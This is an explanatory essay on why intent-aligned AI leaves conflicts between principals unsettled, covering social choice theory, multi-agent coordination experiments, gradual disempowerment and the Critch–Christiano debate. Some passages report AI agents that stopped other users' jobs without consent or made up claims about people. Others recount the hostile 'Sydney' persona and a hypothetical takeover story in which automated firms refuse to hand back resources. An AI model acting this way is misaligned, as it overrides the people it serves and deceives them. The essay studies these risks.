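# Strengthening Institutions That Settle Value Conflicts With AI, Alongside Intent Alignment

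## What does intent alignment leave undecided?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of its technical work concerns the relation between one system and whoever instructs it. But the people who give instructions often want incompatible things, such as a landlord and a tenant, two firms seeking the same licence, or a government and its opposition. Markets, courts, legislatures and negotiations currently settle these conflicts. Some researchers build AI tools that help settle them by mediating between the parties, running very large public discussions, designing voting rules or checking that people keep their agreements. Whether AI safety needs that work alongside alignment depends first on what alignment would settle by itself if it succeeded.

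### Trying, succeeding, and being good for everyone

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave one of the narrowest definitions of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). H is the system's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

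An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it does so badly. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes apples is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant may also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or, in an example from Christiano, accidentally build an unaligned AI.

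In a post that ranks AI research areas by their value for human survival, Andrew Critch says a system has intent alignment if it tries to do what a person or institution wants, and impact alignment if it succeeds. Evan Hubinger (2020) uses the terms differently in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. For Hubinger, an agent has impact alignment if it takes no action that "we" would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic, and intent alignment plus reliable competence is enough to achieve this. Critch's version is more useful for thinking about conflict because it keeps the principal's wishes as the standard, while the people included in Hubinger's "we" may not agree on what is bad.

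Neither property amounts to alignment with human values in general. A landlord's assistant that drafts a lawful eviction notice, files it on time and gets the tenant out has both, whether or not the eviction was right. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a forum post, uses "aimability" for getting a system to do what its user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Christiano's definition covers only aimability. Critch thinks goalcraft is important too, but sees it as what AI governance, at least in democracies, is already about.

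### Human values as a target

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to aiming directly at human values, the broader goal, because they define no unique, fixed target. People disagree about what the target should be, and their behaviour gives only partial evidence of what they want. Their values also change, partly because of AI systems. People who deal with AI every day may come to accept things from it that they would once have refused. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, found that the field has under-examined both what human values are and whose should count.

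Standard training methods implicitly answer the second question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Each answer gets a single score for everybody, so the method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth.

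*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people really do disagree. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores it can assign, the reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This is in effect an eighteenth-century voting rule, and it favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. It is a defensible way to combine opinions, but the people who supplied the comparisons never chose it.

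Intent alignment avoids having to determine what humanity values by naming a principal, H, and requiring the system only to do what H wants. This mostly works for one user. Christiano concedes that "what H wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and people hold contradictory wishes and change their minds. But the system can ask H when H's wishes are unclear, and H has the standing to settle the question. When two principals have opposed wishes, neither has the standing to settle the conflict between them.

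Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, already covers the case where Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent negotiating for another. Claude is meant to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. These limits go beyond intent alignment alone and rule out some bad conduct, but they do not determine how two people with legitimate claims should divide what they both want. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues more generally that a system can perform almost perfectly, in full view, and still serve one group of people at the expense of another. LaCroix concludes that "aligned for whom" is a question of governance.

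### One or many people, one or many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and David Krueger (2020) classify cases by the number of people and the number of AI systems, in that order.

- **Single/single:** one person delegates to one system. This is the case Christiano's definition describes.
- **Single/multi:** one person delegates to several systems, as when a programmer directs a team of coding agents.
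- **Multi/single:** several people delegate to one system. An AI mediator, which serves disagreeing parties at once and proposes terms they could accept, belongs here.
- **Multi/multi:** several people delegate to several systems. AI delegates, each of which speaks, bargains or votes for one principal, meet in this setting.

An organisation can count as one person in this scheme if it is united enough, though Critch and Krueger don't specify when it is. In such an organisation, somebody has settled the internal disagreements before the AI system receives its instructions.

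With several people and one system, "what H wants" is undefined until someone combines their wishes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore describes aligning any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person as a social choice problem. With several people and several systems, each system can be perfectly aligned with its own principal while the principals still conflict with one another.

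Critch and Krueger expect the single/single case not to last. Outsiders will want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. Sellers will distribute copies, and rivals will imitate it. Critch and Krueger leave undecided whether people could then coordinate well enough by ordinary means, without technical work done in advance.

### What existing institutions count

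Aggregation means turning many people's differing wishes or judgements into one decision. Every institution that does it counts some things and disregards others. Suppose three neighbours, Ivo, Marta and Selim, disagree about whether a vacant site should become a park, a clinic or a block of flats.

A market gives the site to the highest bidder. Each neighbour's bid reflects how much they want it, but only up to what they can pay. The bids leave out the needs of a patient with no money. They also leave out the shade that a tall building casts on the house next door, unless the law puts a price on that shade.

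A court would ask who owns the site and what the planning rules allow. How badly Ivo wants a park is usually irrelevant. The judge applies rules that others made earlier and hears mainly from people who have the right and the means to bring a case.

The appeal of a referendum is that each voter gets one vote whatever their wealth, but a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. Legislators can take some account of how strongly people feel by trading support across issues, but voters then influence the outcome indirectly, through parties and representatives.

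Negotiation can cover nearly everything, including how strongly people care, unusual details, payments, and promises about the next site. But the results tend to favor whoever would lose least by walking away, and people left out of the negotiation depend on the goodwill of the participants.

Intent-aligned assistants would help people prepare better bids, legal briefs, campaigns and offers, but would not change the procedures that weigh these against each other.

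### A majority that goes in a circle

Some disagreements are really about facts, and good assistants could dissolve many of those. A value conflict is what remains when people agree on the facts and still want or prize different things. Say the three neighbours have perfectly aligned assistants, have learned all there is to know about the site, and end up with these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
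|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | A (park) | B (clinic) | C (flats) |
| Marta | B (clinic) | C (flats) | A (park) |
| Selim | C (flats) | A (park) | B (clinic) |

They vote on the options in pairs, and each vote splits two to one. Ivo and Selim choose the park over the clinic, Ivo and Marta choose the clinic over the flats, and Marta and Selim choose the flats over the park. Whatever the neighbours choose, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it.

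If the neighbours vote in rounds, the order of voting determines the winner, because whichever option sits out the first round wins the final. The flats win if the first vote is between the park and the clinic, and the park wins if it is between the clinic and the flats.

Better assistants do not help, because the majority preferences form a cycle even when every assistant reports its principal's ranking faithfully. A clever assistant would also notice that the order of voting matters and push for the order that suits its principal, so the neighbours would quarrel over the agenda instead of the site. Training one shared model on the neighbours' comparisons does not help either. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda score of one half and earn the same reward. The model then favours whatever it favoured before the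 training.

Might some cleverer way of combining rankings do better than majority voting? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that none can do everything one would like. Arrow asked five things of a social choice rule, a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It accepts any rankings people might have.
- It returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
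- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails the second. Borda counting, which awards points by an option's position in each voter's ranking, fails the fifth, so voters can help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last.

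Arrow's theorem supports only the modest conclusion that when rankings clash in this way, the neighbours have to bring in something besides the rankings, which a loyal assistant for each of them does not provide. The political scientist William Riker drew a stronger conclusion, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that a reasonable procedure does not have to satisfy all five demands. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people, and a rule that may use richer information than rankings is less constrained. Only 12 of the 216 ways in which three people can strictly rank three options produce a circle. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also points out that societies have grown better off without ever resolving their value conflicts, although it attributes this partly to slow feedback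 and institutional friction, which advanced AI could reduce.

### What can break the circle

A new option can settle the disagreement. Suppose an architect sketches a small clinic with a few flats above it and a garden behind, and each neighbour ranks this design second. It beats the park, the clinic and the flats by two votes to one each. Searching for such options is the core of mediation, in which a third party helps people reach an agreement without imposing one. An AI mediator could try far more designs than an architect could, though someone must still decide what it should look for.

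In deliberation, people exchange reasons before they decide, and may also revise their rankings. Suppose that after some discussion Selim, who at first put the clinic last, comes to see the question as how much to build, and so ranks flats first, clinic second and park third. The clinic now beats both alternatives, and nobody has given up a favourite. The neighbours share a scale, from no building to a great deal, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their own favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such "single-peaked" preferences, majority voting never goes in a circle and the middle voter's favourite wins. A 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that real discussion sometimes moves people towards such preferences. But Selim's ranking could also have changed because Selim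 got tired or faced a more persuasive assistant, and the vote would look the same.

Side payments take into account how strongly people prefer each option, which rankings leave out. Suppose the flats are worth 40,000 euros to Selim, 6,000 to Marta and nothing to Ivo, and no other use is worth more than 10,000 to anyone. Selim can pay Ivo 11,000 and Marta 5,000 and keep 24,000, which leaves all three better off than the park or the clinic could. This works only if Selim has the money and the deal is binding, since under plain majority rule any two of them could cancel it and share the gains at the third's expense. Ivo also has an incentive to exaggerate how much the loss of the park would hurt. Mechanism design, the study of rules that produce a wanted collective outcome when participants act in their own interest, addresses this last problem.

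Finally, the neighbours can agree on a procedure and accept its result. They might draw lots for the order of voting, or take turns choosing as sites come up. They might count Borda points, though every option here gets three, so they would also need a coin toss to break the tie. Each procedure gives them a decision they can accept because of how it was made, even though it doesn't discover what the three jointly want. Großmann objects that proposals of this kind move the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the second problem is often easier. Ivo, Marta and Selim will face other decisions together, and none of them knows who will be outvoted next time, so they may well agree to toss a coin even if they still disagree about the park.

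## Can AI systems that serve their users well still make collective decisions worse?

Ivo, Marta and Selim can settle their dispute with a coin only if other people keep the procedure going. A planning office has to read their objections, a court has to enforce their deal, and the council has to care what they think. Intent-aligned assistants would leave these institutions' rules as they are, but would change how much paperwork the office receives, how fast the other side can act, and perhaps how much the council needs its residents. So the institutions could make worse decisions even if each assistant did exactly what its principal wanted.

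The evidence that AI systems can make collective decisions worse while serving their users well is uneven. In experiments, AI agents with different principals have already mismanaged things they shared. The worry that AI will swamp public offices starts from an argument about costs. The most alarming claim, that markets and governments will stop serving people they no longer need, is a forecast.

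### One agent each, or one agent for all

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of simulated users a resource too small to meet everyone's requests. They compared two arrangements, one in which a single agent, the coordinator, served the whole group, and one in which each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The researchers ran up to five frontier models through 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times per scenario and arrangement. The models could easily handle any one request, so a difference in results between the arrangements would suggest a coordination problem rather than a lack of skill.

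The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of the fixes that made it in, as a share of the best plan | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
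| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |
| Group meal order or trip | One member's special request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate |

Agents did worst at managing the overnight budget. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that AI models process, but a budget of only 100 million. A good plan runs the important jobs and drops the rest. But many agents never did anything, and this problem was worse in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models interfered too much instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher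 than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when agents treat some individuals badly.

In the group orders, one user had a special request, such as paying more than an even share so the others could pay less. The agent that placed the order almost always received the request, but it had the message in view when it paid in only 47% to 67% of completed team runs, depending on the model. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without this change.

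At the clinic, agents that shared patient notes and a calendar but could not message each other did at least as well as agents that could, for four of the five models. Opus 5's agents often had the facts they needed but still booked the urgent patient for a later day, because a same-day visit meant moving someone's routine appointment. The researchers then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rates for the coordinators, which did not have these extra instructions.

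Separate agents can do well if they share a rule about whose claim comes first. In the budget setting, an extra agent with no jobs of its own could supply that rule. When the researchers told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can count on having such an agent in shared systems that develop without a designer.

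The experiments were limited to simulations in which the researchers had assigned a value to every job, so there was a best plan to find. No such score exists for choosing between a park and a clinic. The agents were also far from perfectly aligned with their users. More than half of the Claude teams' group-order runs contained a made-up claim about a person, according to an AI judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgment. The results show that today's agents coordinate badly without common rules, but not that perfectly aligned agents would, or that users who disagreed about what matters would accept a coordinator's priorities.

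### Good parts and a bad whole

Großmann makes the general claim that alignment does not compose. A group of individually safe systems may not be safe, and even a safe group may produce bad results once it interacts with courts, competitors and customers, so somebody has to check again at each level.

Part of this follows from the definition of intent alignment, since Ivo's agent and Selim's have no common principal. But groups can also go wrong by a standard that their members share. Großmann cites an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed ethical principles less well. In a model of opinion dynamics by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform could drive a whole population of agents towards the opposite of each agent's default position. Großmann concedes that neither study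 shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Feedback can do similar damage without any agents talking to each other. Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied software that sends police where past records show crime. More patrols in a district produce more recorded crime there, which leads the software to send even more patrols. This loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go, and each day's deployment looks sensible given the data.

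The claim is only that serving each user well does not guarantee good collective decisions, and the clinic experiment shows that collective results can also be better than expected. Still, testing each company's assistant carefully does not show that the courts and markets they all use will keep working well.

### When an objection costs nothing

Suppose the planning office can read 100 objections a week and usually gets 80. Residents then start using good AI assistants, and the number triples to 240. The backlog now grows by 140 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 1,400 objections, which would take fourteen weeks to read even if no more arrived. No resident has lied or broken a rule, and one who held back out of consideration would only lose influence.

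Many institutions rely on this kind of friction without having planned to. Anyone could submit hundreds of comments to a government agency, but few people had the time. Guzman Piedrahita, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that AI can flood agencies with "paralyzing volumes of input". They think current AI is enough to do this, because the problem comes from the number of people using the systems, not from any particular harmful output.

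When writing an objection took a weekend, sending one also showed that its author cared quite a lot, which a vote does not show. Once an assistant can write it in a minute, the planning office can no longer tell the family next to the site from somebody who clicked a button. The office will probably respond by charging a fee, limiting length, reading a random sample or having an AI system summarise the objections. Each response would affect whose wishes count. For example, fees exclude people who can't afford them, and a summary can leave out the only letter that mentions an underground stream.

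Some of the additional filings come from tenants with a strong case who could never afford a lawyer, and a court that hears from them is doing its job better. A rise in filings per month therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the load has damaged real courts, regulators and consultations. We would also need to know the time to a decision and have some measure of how many good points the officials missed. Großmann describes the mechanism without giving such figures, and treats agents overwhelming public submission systems as something to prepare for. The danger seems plausible, but its present size is an open question.

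The extra capacity will also be unequal. Suppose a developer's agents file 400 submissions and the residents' agents file 100. If an office reads a random fifth of them, about 80 of the 100 it reads will be from the developer. Both sides have loyal assistants, but the developer can pay for more of them and has more practice at using them. Speed matters too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical powerful company whose AI gets an infrastructure project approved so quickly that the many people it will uproot have no chance to oppose it democratically. Companies have long used money to gain political influence. Whether AI widens the gap depends partly on whether good legal help becomes cheap faster than the well-funded side finds new uses for its money.

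### What gets lost on the way up

An institution can also go wrong by pursuing a metric that poorly reflects what people want. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommender system represents this wish as engagement, the company represents engagement as daily active users, and the market represents those as quarterly revenue. Each measure reflects the original wish a little less accurately than the one before. A recommender that faithfully serves its company will then keep people scrolling, because that is what the company wants.

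Social media companies did this without very advanced AI. Stronger AI could make it worse because a rough measure of a goal often works only until somebody optimises hard for it. Großmann points to an experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who optimised a model against an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. As they optimised harder, performance on the real goal first improved and then declined. The experiment concerned reward models, not companies, but the same problem is familiar from sales targets and school tests.

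Edelman and colleagues use school tests to illustrate another difficulty, which is that people may lose the means to say what they want together. Politicians argue about how to raise test scores, and parents use the scores to choose schools. Many of them might prefer schools that produce creative or well-rounded citizens, but ballots and league tables give them no way to say so. An assistant that helps each parent find the best-scoring school does what the parent asked and adds to the pressure on schools to raise scores. Voters could in principle change the target, but democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while the technology changes much faster.

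Edelman and colleagues conclude that AI systems and institutions need to be aligned at the same time, and that both should use richer descriptions of what people value, which they call thick models of value. For markets, they suggest AI intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers. An intermediary might pay an AI company according to how much its assistant improved users' lives, instead of paying a flat subscription. For government, they suggest AI representatives that negotiate quickly on the public's behalf and give reasons people can audit.

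These research proposals could bring back the original problem. Once money depends on a measure of human flourishing, companies will try to raise the measure. A fast AI representative has to guess what citizens would say about a situation they have never considered, and citizens may find out only after it has made the deal. Edelman and colleagues list both problems among their open questions. Their diagnosis does not depend on these proposals, though, and seems sound to the extent that the distortions already exist without advanced AI.

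### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so neglecting people harms the institution. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more than it appears to, because nobody has ever seen an institution that didn't need people's work. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and strikes and boycotts lose much of their force as well. This can happen even if every AI system does what the firm or ministry using it asks.

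Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn by working, and businesses make what people will buy. The economic argument is that AI could change this by becoming a cheaper substitute in nearly every job. Firms that kept human staff or slow human oversight would lose customers to firms that didn't. Income would then go to whoever owns the AI, and businesses would produce what those owners want. People might still live well on dividends or state payments while having little say over what the economy does. In a harsher version of the argument, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy.

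The warning signs could be misleading. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore not refute the argument. This pattern is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test while there is still time to act on it.

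The paper's argument about culture is similar. Ideas, habits and stories have always needed people to carry them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and learn from cultural material, which weakens that limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it. Much of the spread still came from people's fascination with the character.

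Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push rulers towards more inclusive institutions. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, so a regime takes a risk if it mistreats their families. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would face less of this pressure, whatever its constitution. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised ministers.

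The closest thing to a historical test is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and become less answerable to everyone else. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because oil states still need human soldiers and differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remained one. Institutions that are already strong may keep working for some time after the original reasons for them have weakened. That would give societies more time to adapt, but it would not show that the institutions will last.

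If the economy failed people, a healthy government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But the state would then support its citizens instead of being supported by them, so people would depend even more on the state behaving well. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also point out that the economy, culture and state influence one another whether or not this benefits people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to change both laws and attitudes.

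Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. Governments and researchers could measure human influence, for example by tracking the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Governments could also require human oversight, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue progressively. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because they give up some of AI's benefits and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. People could gain more influence through faster democratic processes, AI delegates, and tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Finally, researchers would have to work out what it means for a whole society of people and AI systems to serve human interests.

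Coordination tools belong to the third group, and the paper does not present them as especially promising. It says more direct democracy might not help, because AI-driven culture could change voters' views and lead them to steer the state in a direction they would once have rejected. It also says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in this account all make things worse, while in real societies people also resist. They form opinions about what a technology is doing to them, organise, and change its course. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are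 skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

AI would also affect countries differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and welfare states to soften some of the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Anyone who forecasts permanent, worldwide disempowerment has to explain why these differences would not matter. The forecast might even prove false because it was made, if enough people believe it and act in time. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the mere expectation of advanced AI.

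This is a fair criticism of any single predicted path, but a weaker reason to expect a good ending. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. A failed revolt can also strengthen the order it attacks. Moreover, the historical cases involve employers who needed workers. A writers' strike hurts studios because they want scripts. If a studio could get equally good scripts from an AI system, the writers could still appeal to voters and audiences, but a strike would do the studio little harm.

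The disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to work while human labour still matters, and Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a lot of it in that period. Kulveit and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens if that period passes without lasting protections. Where countries differ, a cautious one could show the others a better path, or it could fall behind rivals that automate faster and then come under pressure to copy them. Loyal assistants might help people see the danger and act together, which is one of the points Critch and Christiano disagree about.

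### Old problems with new machinery

One could object that AI safety has little to study here, since rich companies lobbied, courts had backlogs and schools taught to the test long before language models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the related view that people and institutions will go on mediating AI's effects, as they have with other technologies. Großmann agrees but replies that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and that this adaptation can create new risks. The planning office that starts to summarise objections by machine is a small example.

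The objection is mostly right about where the problems come from. Nearly every harm observed in this debate has a precedent, and AI adds speed, volume and a lower price. But intent alignment would not necessarily solve these problems, since a perfectly obedient AI would have helped a tobacco company lobby more effectively. The objection does show that AI tools should be judged against ordinary reforms. A planning office might gain more from setting a page limit, hiring more staff or charging developers for the time they use than from a sophisticated deliberation platform.

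The hard case is a government that can do without most of its people, which has no precedent. States adopted many reforms, such as public schooling and wider voting rights, partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A state that needed neither would have to keep those reforms for some other reason, and strong reforms would be easier to put in place while states still need workers and soldiers.

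## Would aligned AI improve institutions without a separate effort?

Loyal AI assistants might do much of the work of strengthening institutions without anyone planning it, because people would use them to negotiate, draft agreements and monitor officials. Paul Christiano expects something like this if alignment succeeds, but also wants people to reform institutions directly. Andrew Critch thinks loyal assistants could leave society less stable. The two argued about this in 2020 and 2021, mostly in comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

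### Ten research areas, scored

The argument started with *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), in which Critch scored ten fields by how much new work in each would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Field | What its researchers try to do | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
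| Accountability | Make it possible to hold people responsible for what AI systems do | 8 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions | 7 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6 |
| Human-robot interaction | Help people and machines work together | 6 |
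| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems causing harm on the way to a goal | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | 2 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 |

Critch gave preference learning a score of only 1. Companies will pay for this research anyway, because knowing what customers like helps them sell products and advertisements. Progress also brings powerful systems to market sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about them. Critch thought the same of alignment research in general, and valued it mainly for what it teaches the people who do it.

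In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch said the greatest danger comes from the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners, which companies have no commercial incentive to prevent. A company will lose customers if its assistant misreads them, but it loses nothing if the assistant helps to overload a planning office.

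Critch was right that industry would take up preference learning, which is now a standard part of training chatbots. But the made-up claims in Paliskara and colleagues' group-order runs suggest that industry has not yet solved alignment. It is safer to predict that companies will work on alignment than that they will solve it in time.

The case for computational social choice is partly political. Governments rarely require what companies can call impossible, and a company can dismiss a demand more easily if the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away than if they are one year away. Researchers who work out how an AI system could answer to many people at once therefore make it easier for the public to insist that AI systems do so.

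Critch also predicts that developers of aligned AI will face economic and political pressure to sell it instead of hoarding it. Once it is widespread, Critch expects society to become harder to understand and events to move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms will have to help govern other algorithms. Critch doesn't think social choice theory is ready for this, and considers current law much better than what many computer scientists would replace it with. But Critch calls leaving the problem to future AI systems "a terrible idea", because people would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

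Research about groups didn't always score higher. Interpretability usually concerns one person and one system, but it got an 8, partly because rival countries may find it easier to make treaties about AI systems they can inspect. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got only a 2 because Critch expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

### Safer AI, or the same AI sooner?

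Critch's low opinion of alignment research depends on how companies decide when to release a product. He roughly assumes that a company releases a system as soon as it reaches a set level of reliability, say, 95%. Better research then lets the company release the system earlier, but customers get a 95% reliable system either way.

Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh several qualities against each other. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 150, and both are now 70. Without a research advance, the engineers raise both to 75 and release it. With an advance that adds 10 points of reliability, they release it with reliability at 80 and speed at 70, so customers get a slower but more reliable system.

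Critch replied that reliability matters enough to be treated as the only factor. But Microsoft's later release of Bing with its "Sydney" character fits Christiano's view better, since qualities other than reliability must have mattered a lot. Alignment research can probably improve released systems as well as speed up their release. The commenter Nisan added that good alignment techniques would make it easier to demand that companies stop selling systems that do things nobody wants. Critch makes the same political argument for social choice research.

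### What loyal assistants could do for institutions

Christiano described two ordinary ways that aligned assistants could contribute to collective decisions. Firms and governments, which already act for groups of people, could use aligned AI much as an individual does. AI systems that each represent one person could also deal with one another in markets and democracies. Critch had said that using alignment directly to make the world safer was essentially a plan to take over the world, and Christiano responded by mentioning that aligned AI could help negotiate and draft agreements.

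Christiano still thought that reforming institutions in anticipation of AI was one of the best things anyone could do, and that making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society was among the most important kinds of research besides alignment. But neither looked much like computational social choice, and Christiano doubted that computer scientists were the best people for the work. The planning office, for instance, may get more help from a good lawyer than from a new theorem about voting.

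Rohin Shah, who then wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that alignment techniques could serve Critch's own purpose. The public often makes vague demands of AI, such as that it should be fair. Shah suggested that developers could meet such a demand by identifying which behaviour is acceptable, training the system towards it, and making sure that the system keeps it up in new situations. The last two steps are close to preference learning and robustness, the fields Critch scored lowest. This would work well once people agreed on which behaviour was fair, but Ivo, Marta and Selim would still have to settle what a fair use of the site is.

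### Turning up the volume

Critch answered that giving everyone a loyal assistant amounts to "turning up the volume" on each person's agency, which doesn't automatically make society healthier and could hasten a destructive outcome. He argued that making assistants even more loyal would not help. They should also fit into society, meaning that people other than the user can see what the assistants are doing and that it is beneficial and fair, because otherwise people will fight about it.

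Christiano anticipated part of this. He argued that if society becomes too complicated for people to follow, they will need assistants that explain it and represent them faithfully, and that building those assistants is an alignment problem. This is a good reply to the worry about confusion, but it is weaker on conflict, because Ivo and Selim could both understand the planning dispute perfectly and still escalate it.

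Critch then supplied the extinction stories that the ranking had lacked. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or system causes it. In one story, companies automate their management. The most automated ones trade faster and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. By the time people realise that it no longer serves them, it is too well defended to stop, and it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans, unlike machines, need.

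Critch imagined how this could happen even if every system were aligned. An automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the system to skip them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the checks, but the boards fail to agree to do so.

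Christiano replied that a system which keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. The definition of intent alignment supports each of them on a different part of the story. A system that warns the board and then follows its instructions is trying to do what the board wants, but that isn't true of a system that refuses to return the company's resources when asked. So competition could explain how boards lose touch with their companies, but the story's ending seems to also require misaligned systems.

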